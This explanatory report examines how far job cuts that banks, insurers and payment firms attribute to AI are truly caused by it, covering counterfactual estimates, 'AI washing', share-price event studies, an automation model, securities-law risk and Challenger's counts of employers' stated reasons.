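# AI-Attributed Job Cuts in Finance: How Much Is Automation and How Much Is Cost-Cutting

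## What counts as a job cut caused by AI

Since 2025, banks, insurers and payment firms have increasingly named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for cutting jobs. Unions, academics and some of the firms' executives dispute how much of the work AI has taken over.

Barclays, the British bank, announced 5,000 job cuts in October 2026, about 5% of its workforce, and linked them to its growing use of AI. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, thought it was a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because the bank was also running a wide cost-cutting programme. Barclays's chief executive had described AI as "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The trade union Unite called the technology an "excuse".

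An *AI-attributed job cut* is any cut that the employer, or someone counting employers' statements, links to AI. AI may not have caused the cut, so job cuts caused by AI need a separate definition.

### Staffing with AI and staffing without it

AI has caused job cuts when a firm employs fewer people than it would have if AI had not been available. The size of the effect is the difference between those two staffing levels. Actual staffing is listed in annual reports, but researchers have to estimate staffing without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. They usually do this from similar firms or occupations that AI reached later or not at all.

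If a bank cuts 5,000 jobs in a year but would have cut 4,000 of them without AI, then AI caused 1,000 of the cuts, even if the bank attributes all 5,000 to AI in its press release. If another bank adds 2,000 jobs but would have added 5,000 without AI, then AI has removed 3,000 jobs, even though the bank has no cuts to announce.

For an estimate based on this definition, we have to look outside finance. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that were already customers of GitHub, a platform for storing and managing computer code, when it launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses. Average hiring of technical staff at these firms fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. To find Copilot's share of the drop, Raymond and Dillon estimated how many people each firm would have hired in 2024 without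 it. They used the timing of firms' GitHub contract reviews, which follow schedules that predate Copilot. Firms with earlier reviews tended to adopt the tool earlier, for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans.

The share of the decline attributed to Copilot depends on how far the measured effect is extended. Applying the average effect of an early review to all the firms attributes 10% of the decline to Copilot. Applying the larger effect on firms that adopted because of a review, but only to that share of adopters, gives 19%. If every adopter responded as strongly as those firms did, the figure would be 51%. Raymond and Dillon offer the three numbers as illustrative benchmarks. Their estimates differ by a factor of five even though they had the vendor's own adoption records and a good natural experiment, which is much more evidence than a bank's press release provides.

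The phrase "had AI not been available" could also mean unavailable to one firm or to every firm. Raymond and Dillon compare a firm that adopts a tool with the same firm not adopting it, assuming everything else stays the same. A bank might also cut jobs because it lost customers to a rival that uses AI better. AI would have caused those cuts too, but a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would attribute them to something else.

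### Four routes from AI to a job cut

Most people think of AI job cuts as substitution, in which AI already in use does work that the departed staff used to do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) claimed this when it cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an automated voice system for phone calls, but it later withdrew the claim. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes a bank spokesperson conceding that the roles "were not redundant". The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls had been rising all along and that the bank was offering overtime to cope with them. The case suggests a fairly direct test for substitution, which is whether people have less work left to do.

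An anticipatory cut is one a firm makes because it expects AI to do the work later. The German lender Commerzbank tied 3,000 job cuts to its AI investments. Computer Weekly reported that the bank's "next phase of development" would include AI agents to handle account switching, identity checks and contract drafting. AI agents are programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, also relied on a forecast when he cut 4,000 people in February 2026. According to Quartz's *AI isn't replacing workers* (2026), he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year and said he preferred to get there on his own terms. Such forecasts may well turn out right, but nobody can check them when the cuts are made.

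Firms also cut jobs to free money for spending on AI. The staff who leave in such a funding cut may have been doing work that no AI system can do and that still needs doing. Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, told Fortune (2026) that he did not believe AI was replacing whole jobs, and that companies were trimming labour, their biggest expense, to offset their spending on AI. Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, came close to describing a funding cut. In The Star's *StanChart CEO says AI to replace 'lower-value human capital'* (2026), chief executive Bill Winters denied that a plan to remove more than 15% of support staff by 2030 was cost cutting, and spoke of replacing some staff with "investment capital". The bank also expects AI to streamline the work, so the plan is also partly anticipatory. Visa was vaguer. Biswas reported for Reuters that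 it planned to cut about 2,600 jobs to "reinvest in our highest potential opportunities", which could mean AI as well as other things.

A relabelled cut is one that a firm attributes to AI when the cause is something else entirely. Burleigh (2025), in *Is AI really killing finance and banking jobs?*, collected expert opinion on the 2025 layoffs at JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The experts mostly blamed hiring sprees during the pandemic and an uncertain economy. Robert Seamans of New York University saw "a little bit of smoke and mirrors" in companies' talk of AI, which is easier to blame than weak demand or a firm's own hiring mistakes. None of the experts estimated what the banks would have done without AI.

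A single announcement can mix all of these. PayPal, the online payments company, reported falling profit and a weak outlook alongside plans for deep job cuts. Fox Business' *PayPal eyes 20% job cuts as profit falls, outlook weakens* describes a new chief executive who is pushing to cut costs, partly by using more AI, and expects to reinvest about $1.5 billion of savings in growth. Each route may account for some of the jobs, so asking which one PayPal took is probably the wrong approach.

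Substitution, anticipatory and funding cuts all pass the counterfactual test, because the firm would have kept the staff without AI. Only in substitution has a machine taken over the work. AI can therefore cause most of a bank's cuts while automating very few of the jobs. Much of the public argument arises because some people are asking whether AI caused the cuts and others whether it automated the jobs.

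### What critics mean by AI washing

Critics call mislabelled job cuts "AI washing", after greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental merits. The term first applied to claims about products. Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, used it to describe software vendors whose marketing confused customers about what AI could do. In a finance case of AI washing in this sense, the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with telling clients that they used AI in ways they did not. The firms settled for $400,000 in total. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) still defines the term as false or inflated claims about a firm's AI capabilities. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* describes the newer use, in which a company disingenuously blames AI for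 job cuts.

The older accusation, that a company falsely claimed its product used AI, is much easier to prove than the accusation that a bank falsely blamed AI for layoffs. An investigator can inspect a product to check whether it uses AI, but for layoffs the investigator has to show what the bank would have done without AI.

Critics also disagree about which cuts the term covers. All of them would include relabelled cuts, and some would also include anticipatory ones. Mousavizadeh and Ayles, who run Evident, a company that tracks how banks use AI, argue in *It's not the AI, stupid* (2026) that banks have found a "perfect scapegoat". Their examples include Nordea, a Nordic bank that planned to cut 5% of its staff because it expected AI to deliver savings. They reason that cuts that deep would require banks to rebuild whole processes around AI, which banks had barely begun to do, having so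 far used it to help the same people work faster. This is a strong argument against a claim of substitution, but a weaker one against a bank that openly says it is cutting ahead of the technology, where the fair criticism is that the bank may have guessed wrong.

The narrower meaning of AI washing, crediting AI with job cuts that would have happened anyway, is more useful for sorting evidence. It excludes funding cuts, which firms make to pay for AI, because the spending on AI did cause those cuts. A firm that presents a funding cut as machines taking over the work still misleads people about how AI led to the cut.

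### Announced cuts, layoffs and headcount

News reports often treat different measures of job cuts as if they were the same. An announced cut is a plan, sometimes spread over years. Barclays had already removed 1,000 of the 5,000 roles it planned to cut when it made the plan public. Beautiful Public Data's *Finance Workers Fear the AI Layoff. The Numbers Disagree* compares 265 Citigroup job cuts in official layoff notices, known as WARN notices, with the company's target of 20,000. US law requires larger employers to file these notices before mass layoffs. They leave out small layoffs, job losses outside the US and voluntary departures, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

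Net change in headcount differs from job cuts because it reflects hiring as well as departures. A bank can dismiss people in one department and recruit in another in the same month. Gillespie (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs had warned staff of further job cuts, citing the opportunities that AI offered, while expecting to end the year with more employees than it began with. Under the counterfactual definition, AI may still have reduced employment at a bank whose headcount rose, because the bank might have grown faster without it.

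A bank can also shrink without laying anyone off by not replacing staff who quit or retire, which is known as attrition. Alastair Borthwick, finance chief of Bank of America, told investors, "We can just make decisions not to hire and let the headcount drift down," according to Quartz. Singapore's DBS expected to lose 4,000 roles over three years as AI took on some of the work, and to create around 1,000 new ones, according to Tech.co's *AI Fears Become Reality As Bank Announces Thousands of Layoffs*. It said permanent staff would not be affected. A firm can also delete vacancies, which reduces its number of "roles" without anyone losing a job.

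A bank can cut jobs because of AI without laying anyone off. Suppose a bank has 100,000 staff, and 8% of them, or 8,000 people, leave in an ordinary year. If the bank hires only 3,000 replacements, it ends the year with 5,000 fewer jobs. A newspaper may report 5,000 job cuts even though there were no layoff notices. If the bank would have replaced 6,000 of the leavers without AI, then AI accounts for 3,000 of the 5,000 lost jobs, but that figure would not appear in any document.

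The Copilot study found the same pattern. Adopters hired fewer technical workers, but the rate at which people left did not measurably change, so the effect would not have shown up in layoffs. Total technical headcount was unchanged after a year.

### Who works in a bank, and what they cost

People in the industry divide a bank's staff by distance from the client. The front office deals with clients and includes corporate bankers, traders, wealth advisers and high-street branch staff. The middle office controls risk and checks that the bank obeys its rules. The back office processes, checks and records transactions, from settling trades to setting up loans. Call centres handle customers' questions by phone and chat, and technology departments write and maintain software. Banks draw these lines differently and publish different categories, which makes comparison hard. Barclays said that 60%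 of its cuts would fall on "support functions" and also spoke of needing fewer software developers, whom another bank might count separately.

Much of the work in finance is handling text, forms and routine queries. Office and administrative support, which includes bank tellers, customer service representatives and insurance claims processors, makes up about a quarter of employment in financial activities, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). That share indicates how much work AI might reach, not how much it does now.

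Pay is usually a bank's largest operating cost, often around half of the total, because a bank has no factories and few raw materials apart from money. Investors judge how well a bank controls its costs by the efficiency ratio, which outside the United States usually goes by the name of cost-to-income ratio:

efficiency ratio = operating costs ÷ revenue

Operating costs here exclude the interest a bank pays and its losses on bad loans. Revenue is interest earned minus interest paid, plus fees and trading income. A lower ratio is better.

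Suppose the invented bank of 100,000 staff has revenue of $50 billion and operating costs of $30 billion, or 60% of revenue. If each post costs $150,000 a year, removing 5,000 of them saves $750 million and lowers costs to 58.5% of revenue. If the bank then spends the $750 million on AI and books it as a cost in the same year, costs return to 60% of revenue. In this funding cut, the bank reports the same total costs with 5,000 fewer staff.

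The ratio can also lead a bank to cut jobs with no AI involved. Many banks earn less when interest rates fall, because their loan income drops faster than the interest they pay on deposits. If revenue at the invented bank slips to $46 billion, the ratio rises above 65%, and getting it back to 60% through payroll alone would require cutting 16,000 jobs.

### Other causes that look the same from outside

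Any study has to rule out rival causes, such as interest rates and over-hiring, before it attributes job cuts to AI. Many firms recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, and some later reduction was likely regardless of AI. Raymond and Dillon give an idea of the scale across industries, though not for banks alone. Among firms in their sample that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%, between January 2022 and December 2024.

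Mergers remove jobs because two firms need only one payroll department and one set of systems. American Banker reported former employees' estimates that Visa had cut between 800 and 1,500 jobs after buying Visa Europe, years before anyone could have credited generative AI. Branch closures have removed jobs more slowly, as customers moved to websites and phone apps and banks needed fewer tellers. Technology other than AI caused those losses, but a bank that closes branches while installing a chatbot can easily describe the whole reduction as AI-driven.

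Relocation is harder to separate out, because firms often move work abroad and introduce AI in the same reorganisation. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that Australian unions accuse employers of using AI as cover for offshoring, most recently the airline Qantas, which combined 850 job cuts with overseas outsourcing. When a bank moves work between countries, one country records job losses and another records gains, while global headcount stays the same. AI might in principle speed up relocation by making distant teams easier to work with. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring towards India, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

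The last rival cause is habit. Banks have run cost programmes for decades, and Pim Hilbers of the consultancy BCG told Burleigh that the industry's headcount had been stable to slightly declining over the past ten years, most of which came before generative AI. If a bank was already losing 1,000 posts a year before it bought any AI tools, it would presumably have kept losing them, so the first 1,000 cuts in any new announcement should not be attributed to AI.

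## Why a firm might credit AI for job cuts, or avoid naming it

A bank that would have cut 1,000 jobs even without AI still has to explain the cuts to investors, staff and the press. It can admit that revenue is falling or that it hired too many people, or it can point to AI. Outsiders cannot see what the bank would have done without AI, so its managers have a lot of freedom in choosing a reason. They have motives both to credit AI and to avoid naming it.

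### The argument that firms dress up ordinary cuts

Firms increasingly blame AI for job losses but do not appear to be replacing workers with it on a significant scale, according to Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). Ben May, Oxford Economics' director of global macro research, suspected that some companies were "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story" by talking about technology when the real cause was past over-hiring, NewsNation reported. According to Oxford Economics, as reported in Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026), crediting AI makes a company look forward-thinking to investors, while admitting to weak demand or bad hiring decisions makes it look like a business in trouble.

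May presented this as a suspicion. Oxford Economics relied on economy-wide evidence, such as the lack of any general acceleration in productivity, and acknowledged that the situation could change quickly. Such evidence can make mass replacement look unlikely, but it cannot identify which firms gave a false reason.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*, Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, spoke to the New York Times in January 2026 about firms that lay people off before AI can do their work. She said such a firm can tell the market, "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings." She called this a "very investor-friendly message", more so than admitting that the business is ailing.

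Oxford Economics was describing cuts relabelled as AI-driven, while Kinder was describing cuts made in anticipation of AI. The research firm Forrester uses "AI washing" to describe firms that attribute financially motivated cuts to AI they have yet to introduce. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* reports that Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse more than half of AI-attributed layoffs once they find out how hard it is to replace people with AI so early.

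Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the term in its narrower sense in February 2026, when he said that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He also said there was "some real displacement", and that he did not know the proportions. Altman has a commercial interest in both statements, since OpenAI benefits if it avoids blame for other firms' bad planning and if customers believe its products can do the work.

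In a poll of 1,000 managers by the résumé site Resume.org, summarised by The Biggish, 59% said they framed layoffs as AI-driven because investors respond better to that explanation than to financial reasons. A manager who stressed AI's role in a cut it had partly caused could truthfully say yes, so the figure is probably best read as evidence that the motive is common, not as an estimate of how many AI claims are false.

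### Reasons to leave AI out

Bank executives have often been reluctant to name AI. The Miami Herald's *Job Cuts Driven by AI Are Rising on Wall Street*, a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article, quotes Wells Fargo chief executive Charlie Scharf as saying in December 2025 that most other bank chiefs "are afraid to say" that banks will employ fewer people in future. Scharf had a stake in this claim, because Wells Fargo was cutting staff every quarter and calling his rivals timid made his own bank look candid.

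The behaviour of other banks fits his remark fairly well. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America told employees on television that AI was no threat to their jobs, and less than four months later credited it with helping the bank cut 1,000 jobs. A Citigroup executive described a plan to cut 20,000 jobs as part of a "productivity and efficiency journey". Times reporters found that the six largest US banks all credited AI to some degree with helping to cut jobs, but that few finance leaders would say outright, as people in Silicon Valley do, that AI was eliminating them.

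Firms may avoid naming AI because of how staff react. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on the workplace site Glassdoor. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, reports that sentiment towards AI falls sharply after a company announces layoffs due to AI. Ma explained in the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that workers expect to lose their jobs once they have helped the firm adopt the technology. Glassdoor's own researchers found that the share of reviews mentioning AI that were positive fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*.

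A bank that needs its remaining staff to use AI tools therefore has a reason not to blame AI for their colleagues' departure. Ma also argues that the resentment cancels out the efficiency gains. The evidence for this is an association between staff sentiment and productivity across firms, which would also appear if people at struggling firms wrote more negative reviews.

Unions and lawmakers give firms another reason to avoid naming AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia's claim about its automated voice system was specific enough for the Finance Sector Union to disprove. A vaguer announcement would have been harder to challenge. In the United States, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester has introduced a bill that would require three federal departments to report on AI's effects on the job market. CFO Dive quotes her singling out Block's AI-attributed cuts as an example of mass layoffs happening "at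 an alarming rate".

Investors, staff, unions and senators all read the same press release, so many firms mention AI as only one of several reasons. According to 560 The Answer's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI*, corporate explanations are often very vague and rarely give AI as the only reason. This makes it hard to decide which announcements to count as AI claims.

### What a stated reason is worth

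In a hypothetical example, AI causes 500 of 1,000 job cuts. Firms name AI for all 500, and also for 40% of the other 500 because it sounds better. They therefore name AI for 700 cuts, and the claim is true for 500 of those, or 71%.

If AI caused only 100 of the 1,000 cuts and the firms' habits stayed the same, they would name AI for those 100 and for 40% of the other 900, which is 360. The claim would then be true for 100 of 460 cuts, or about 22%. Firms would be as honest as before, but they would have far more ordinary cuts to mislabel.

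In general:

chance that an AI claim is true = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of cuts that AI caused, t is the share of those cuts that the firm attributes to AI, and f is the share of other cuts that the firm attributes to AI anyway. Critics of AI washing worry that f is high. Scharf's remark concerns t, which will be well below 100% if bank chiefs are afraid to speak. The table repeats the calculation with t at 50%.

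| Cuts AI truly caused (p) | Those that name AI (t) | Other cuts that name AI (f) | All cuts that name AI | Chance an AI claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% | 100% | 40% | 46% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 56% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 41% | 12% |

Firms cite AI for 46% of cuts in the second row and 45% in the third, although AI caused a tenth of the cuts in one case and half in the other. Counting only the stated reasons would not distinguish the two cases.

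A firm's claim that AI caused its job cuts is evidence for that cause only if firms are more likely to name AI when it is true than when it is false. If every firm that cut jobs because of AI said so, and 40% of other firms cutting jobs also named AI, a claim would be 2.5 times as likely when true as when false. If only 50% of the firms cutting jobs because of AI said so, the ratio would drop to 1.25, and a claim would barely change the odds. If banks that were automating kept quiet while banks with falling revenue credited AI, the ratio would fall below one, and a claim would make AI a slightly less likely cause. Nobody has measured these rates for banks.

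### How an event study works

The AI-washing argument rests on a belief about investors, which is easier to test than a belief about motives. If investors like the AI story, share prices should respond when a firm tells it. Economists check this with an event study, which removes the part of a share's movement that the whole market would explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

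The researcher estimates α and β from how the share moved in the months before the announcement. α is the share's usual daily drift, normally close to zero, and β is how strongly it tends to move with the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days, often from the day before the announcement to the day after.

Suppose a bank's β is 1.2 and its α is zero. Over the three days around its announcement, the market returns −1.0%, +0.5% and −0.5%, so the bank's shares should return −1.2%, +0.6% and −0.6%. They actually return −0.7%, +2.1% and −1.1%. The differences, called abnormal returns, are +0.5%, +1.5% and −0.5%, which add up to +1.5%. The raw share price rises only about 0.3%.

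A single result like this is weak evidence. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day by chance, it will vary by about 2.6% over three days, so a 1.5% gain could easily be chance. Researchers therefore average over many announcements, and with 100 of them the random variation in the average falls to about 0.26%.

Averaging does not help when companies announce layoffs together with other news. Cisco, the network equipment maker, announced plans to cut just under 4,000 jobs on the day it reported record quarterly revenue, so the change in its share price can't be divided between the two. Investors may also have expected the cuts, in which case the price moved earlier.

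### How share prices have moved

Analysts at Goldman Sachs linked recent layoff announcements by public companies to their earnings reports and share prices. Investors used to buy shares in companies that were restructuring and sell shares in those that were cutting jobs because sales had fallen, according to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025). The analysts found that the recent increase in announcements came mostly from companies with respectable explanations, such as restructuring driven by automation. Their shares still fell by an average of 2% relative to the broader market (HR Grapevine, *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds*, 2025), and those of companies that cited restructuring fell further.

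Goldman's explanation was that investors did not believe the companies. Those announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower profit growth, so the analysts suggested that the layoffs were really meant to offset rising interest bills and declining profitability. If so, many of these layoffs were cost-cutting relabelled as AI.

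The same figures would also fit funding cuts, in which a company borrows to build AI systems and dismisses staff to help pay for them. Its capital spending, debt and interest would all rise quickly, and profit would lag until the investment paid off. Ma's group found companies that began laying people off before they spent heavily on AI, to free up the money. To tell the two explanations apart, Goldman would have to separate AI spending from other spending. Its comparison is also a poor guide to banks, because they borrow from depositors as their ordinary business, and their interest costs may rise simply because they are growing.

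CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. On 15 May 2026, shares of 13 of them were below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average, according to the business newsletter Briefs. Nike was down about 35% since January, and Salesforce about 32% since September 2025. The headline of TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) states that more than half of the companies fell 25% after layoffs, but omits the ten that did not fall.

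CNBC's tally lists price changes over different periods, and chance could produce much of it. If each share independently had an even chance of rising or falling, at least 13 of 23 would fall about a third of the time. The 25% average is also less striking because it covers only the shares that fell. If shares move randomly by about 1.5% a day, their prices will typically change by about 20% over eight months, and those that end lower will be down by 16% on average. The market was setting records, though, so adjusting for it would make the group look worse.

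Share prices at some of these companies may also have fallen because investors expected AI to hurt their business, regardless of any job cuts. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of news about AI agents, in which companies that service older computer systems lost about 6.4% in the three days around one announcement in February 2026. Similar fears among investors might have hurt the share price of a software company that cut jobs in the same months.

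The closest thing to an academic test comes from Ma's group, which studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average stock return on AI layoff announcements was close to zero. Block's shares jumped, but the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. The article does not give the margin of error or the number of days over which the group measured returns, so a small reward or penalty is still possible.

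The AI-washing argument depends on the difference between naming AI and giving another reason for the same cut, which none of these three exercises measures. If a bank's shares fall 2% when it blames AI but would have fallen 5% had it blamed weak demand, naming AI saved shareholders three percentage points, or $3 billion at a bank worth $100 billion. An event study would still record a fall of 2%. A proper comparison would match AI-attributed cuts with cuts of similar size at similar firms that gave a different reason. Even that would be imperfect, because firms choose which reason to give, and those that can plausibly cite AI may be healthier to begin with.

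Some investors may also be easier to mislead than others. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) sets out to test this with Chinese companies that exaggerate their use of AI, on the hypothesis that long-term institutional shareholders see through the exaggeration while short-term ones temporarily push up the share price. If the same held for layoffs, a chief executive whose bonus depends on next quarter's share price would have more reason to credit AI than one with long-term shareholders.

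Investors have learned to discount such announcements before. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because markets liked them and then never carried out. A few decades ago investors noticed, and the share-price gains stopped. An AI label would likewise lose its value as more firms used it for ordinary cuts. Executives could therefore have a real motive to mislabel cuts even if the reward today is close to zero, particularly if they remember Block's jump better than they know the average.

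### The AI Layoff Trap

Firms might also have a motive to make real cuts that leave all of them worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the drop in that worker's spending is spread across all the firms in the market.

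In the model, N identical firms each choose what fraction a of their workforce to replace. Profit per original job, compared with no automation by anyone, is:

change in profit = s × a − ℓ × A − ½ × k × a²

The saving on each automated job, s, is the wage minus the cost of the AI. A is the firms' average automation rate, and ℓ is the spending lost for each worker replaced. The last term accounts for each further job being harder to automate, and k sets how much harder. With N firms, a change in one firm's own rate, a, changes the average by only 1/N as much, so the firm considers only 1/N of the lost spending. It automates until a = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k. Firms acting together would count all the lost spending and stop at (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

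Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms, AI that costs 30% of a wage, and k equal to one wage. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their earnings on the firms' product. If the wage is $100,000, then s is $70,000 and ℓ is $35,000. Each firm replaces 65% of its staff and gains $1,625 per original job, although all seven would do best at 35%, where each would gain $6,125. A firm that replaced no one while the other six replaced 65% would lose $19,500 per job, so none of them holds back. More firms or better AI increase the excess. Of the remedies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task removes it completely, which is another reason employers might not want lawmakers to hear that AI is behind their layoffs.

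Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model explains why firms might cut too many jobs, but not why they would falsely attribute cuts to AI. Every layoff in the model happens because automation replaces a worker. The model leaves out over-hiring, drops in demand from outside causes, and announcements meant to impress shareholders. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas motivate it partly with Block's layoffs, and they take at face value the company's statement that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, the kind of claim that critics of AI washing dispute.

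They present the result as a vulnerability and say that AI may not yet have displaced enough people for the effect to be detectable. The sign would be profits falling across an industry while its firms lay off many people. They suggest looking in the back offices of competing financial institutions, where regulatory reporting makes adoption and revenue easier to observe. However, the effect may be hard to find in finance alone, because former bank clerks probably account for little of what banks earn. When they cut their spending, most of the loss would fall on shops and landlords. Profits at the largest US banks were also rising in early 2026 as their headcount fell, the opposite of the pattern the model predicts.

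### Whether a false reason could break securities law

The US cases people usually cite as AI washing, such as the SEC's against Delphia and Global Predictions, concern what firms told clients about their products. PYMNTS reports that the Justice Department warned in early 2025 against false AI claims.

The rules against misleading investors apply to explanations of job cuts as well as claims about products. David Shargel, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026), warned that companies "can face serious repercussions" if regulators think their explanations have misled shareholders. To prove fraud under the main US rule, regulators must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Shareholders who sue must also show that the false statement cost them money.

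Relabelled cuts carry the most risk. If a bank tells investors that AI now does the work of 2,000 departed staff, but internal records show that the work has moved to another country, the statement is false and its managers presumably know it. If the bank says instead that it expects AI to do the work, it is making a forecast, and US law gives companies considerable protection from shareholder suits over forecasts that carry specific warnings. A bank that says it is cutting staff to invest in AI will usually be telling the truth.

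Proving that the falsehood mattered could be harder. Lawyers in securities cases often use event studies to do this, and a company accused of inventing an AI explanation could point to Ma's finding that such announcements leave share prices roughly unchanged. Shareholders would have a better case if the AI story had hidden bad news, such as a collapse in new business, and the price dropped when that news came out. But banks publish their revenue every quarter, which limits how long they could hide such a problem. A court would also struggle to find anything false in a phrase like "productivity and efficiency journey".

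## Counts of the reasons employers give

Two US records of the reasons employers give for job cuts differ on AI. One is a monthly tally of announced cuts published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that, in that tally, employers named AI as the reason for 142,393 of the cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026. The other record is New York State's collection of WARN notices. Since March 2025, employers filing these notices have been able to tick a box to show that technology contributed to the layoffs, but none did so in the first year.

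### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts announced by employers based in the United States. According to the exchange operator CME Group (2026), the tally draws on mass layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger also uses companies' own documents. In its *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), most of the month's technology cuts came from one reduction at the computer maker Dell, which had disclosed it in an annual filing.

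Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts each job cut under one industry and one reason. In its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), the numbers for all 26 reasons add up to the total of 529,914 cuts. Many companies give several reasons, so Challenger's staff must either choose one or divide the jobs among them. The monthly reports do not explain how the staff decide.

Challenger added AI as a category in 2023. Some other categories, such as restructuring and cost-cutting, describe what a firm did but not why. By August 2026, Challenger had put 109,522 cuts under those two, almost as many as the 116,175 under AI. A bank that cut jobs because of AI but spoke only of a "productivity and efficiency journey", Citigroup's phrase, would presumably be counted under restructuring or cost-cutting. Challenger put 686 cuts, about one in 770, under relocation abroad. Either few employers moved work to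 other countries or few admitted it. Unions accuse firms of blaming AI for cuts caused by offshoring.

Challenger records the number a company announces, even if the cuts will take years. In November 2026 the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts announced by consumer products companies that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger places some cuts at a company's headquarters, so the Ohio figure probably includes Procter & Gamble jobs in other states and countries, many of which will exist for several more years.

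CME Group warns traders that Challenger's tally does not separate layoffs from attrition, or cuts planned for the next few weeks from those planned for later years. It adds that some of the jobs may be vacancies a firm has decided not to fill, and that some of the cuts may never happen. Challenger also includes workers who accept early retirement or a payment to leave, when the employer announces them as part of a reduction.

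The tally omits jobs that disappear without an announcement, including those a bank loses through attrition, unless it publishes a target. It also omits jobs that firms cut in small batches, which may be getting more common. Fortune (2025) reported a Glassdoor analysis describing a shift from rare, large layoffs to repeated rounds of fewer than 50 people. Cuts that foreign banks make in their home countries are also left out, probably including most of those at Barclays and Standard Chartered.

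Challenger's count for American firms that announce large cuts includes some job losses that have not happened yet, while its count for banks that shrink without announcing it is too low.

### How often employers name AI

Employers attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). In the same months of 2026, they attributed 142,393, or 160% more. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 5% to 21%.

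Part of the rise comes from a change in labelling. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August; YTD Total Highest Since 2020* (2025) lists 20,219 cuts by September 2025 in a separate category for technological updates that probably involved AI. By August 2026 the equivalent category contained 12. Adding the 20,219 to the 2025 figure reduces the increase from 160% to about 90%, so employers clearly still named AI much more often in 2026. Mass federal dismissals also swelled the 2025 total, but removing them only raises AI's share that year from 5% to 6%.

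The share of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 7% in January 2026 and 40% in May, when AI-attributed cuts reached a record 38,579, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). It was back to 7% in August and about 6% for September and October combined. In November it rose to 28%, or 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times the October number, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

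Employers attributed about a thirtieth as many job cuts to AI in October as in May, but their use of AI did not fall by that much. The monthly figures swing so widely because Challenger counts jobs, so one big announcement can dominate a month. Employers attributed 4,680 cuts to AI in February, and Block accounted for most of them if Challenger put its 4,000 cuts in that category. In November, consumer products companies and insurers together announced 22,518 cuts for all reasons. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Newsweek that these were the industries now citing AI, so the plans of Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate could well account for most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month.

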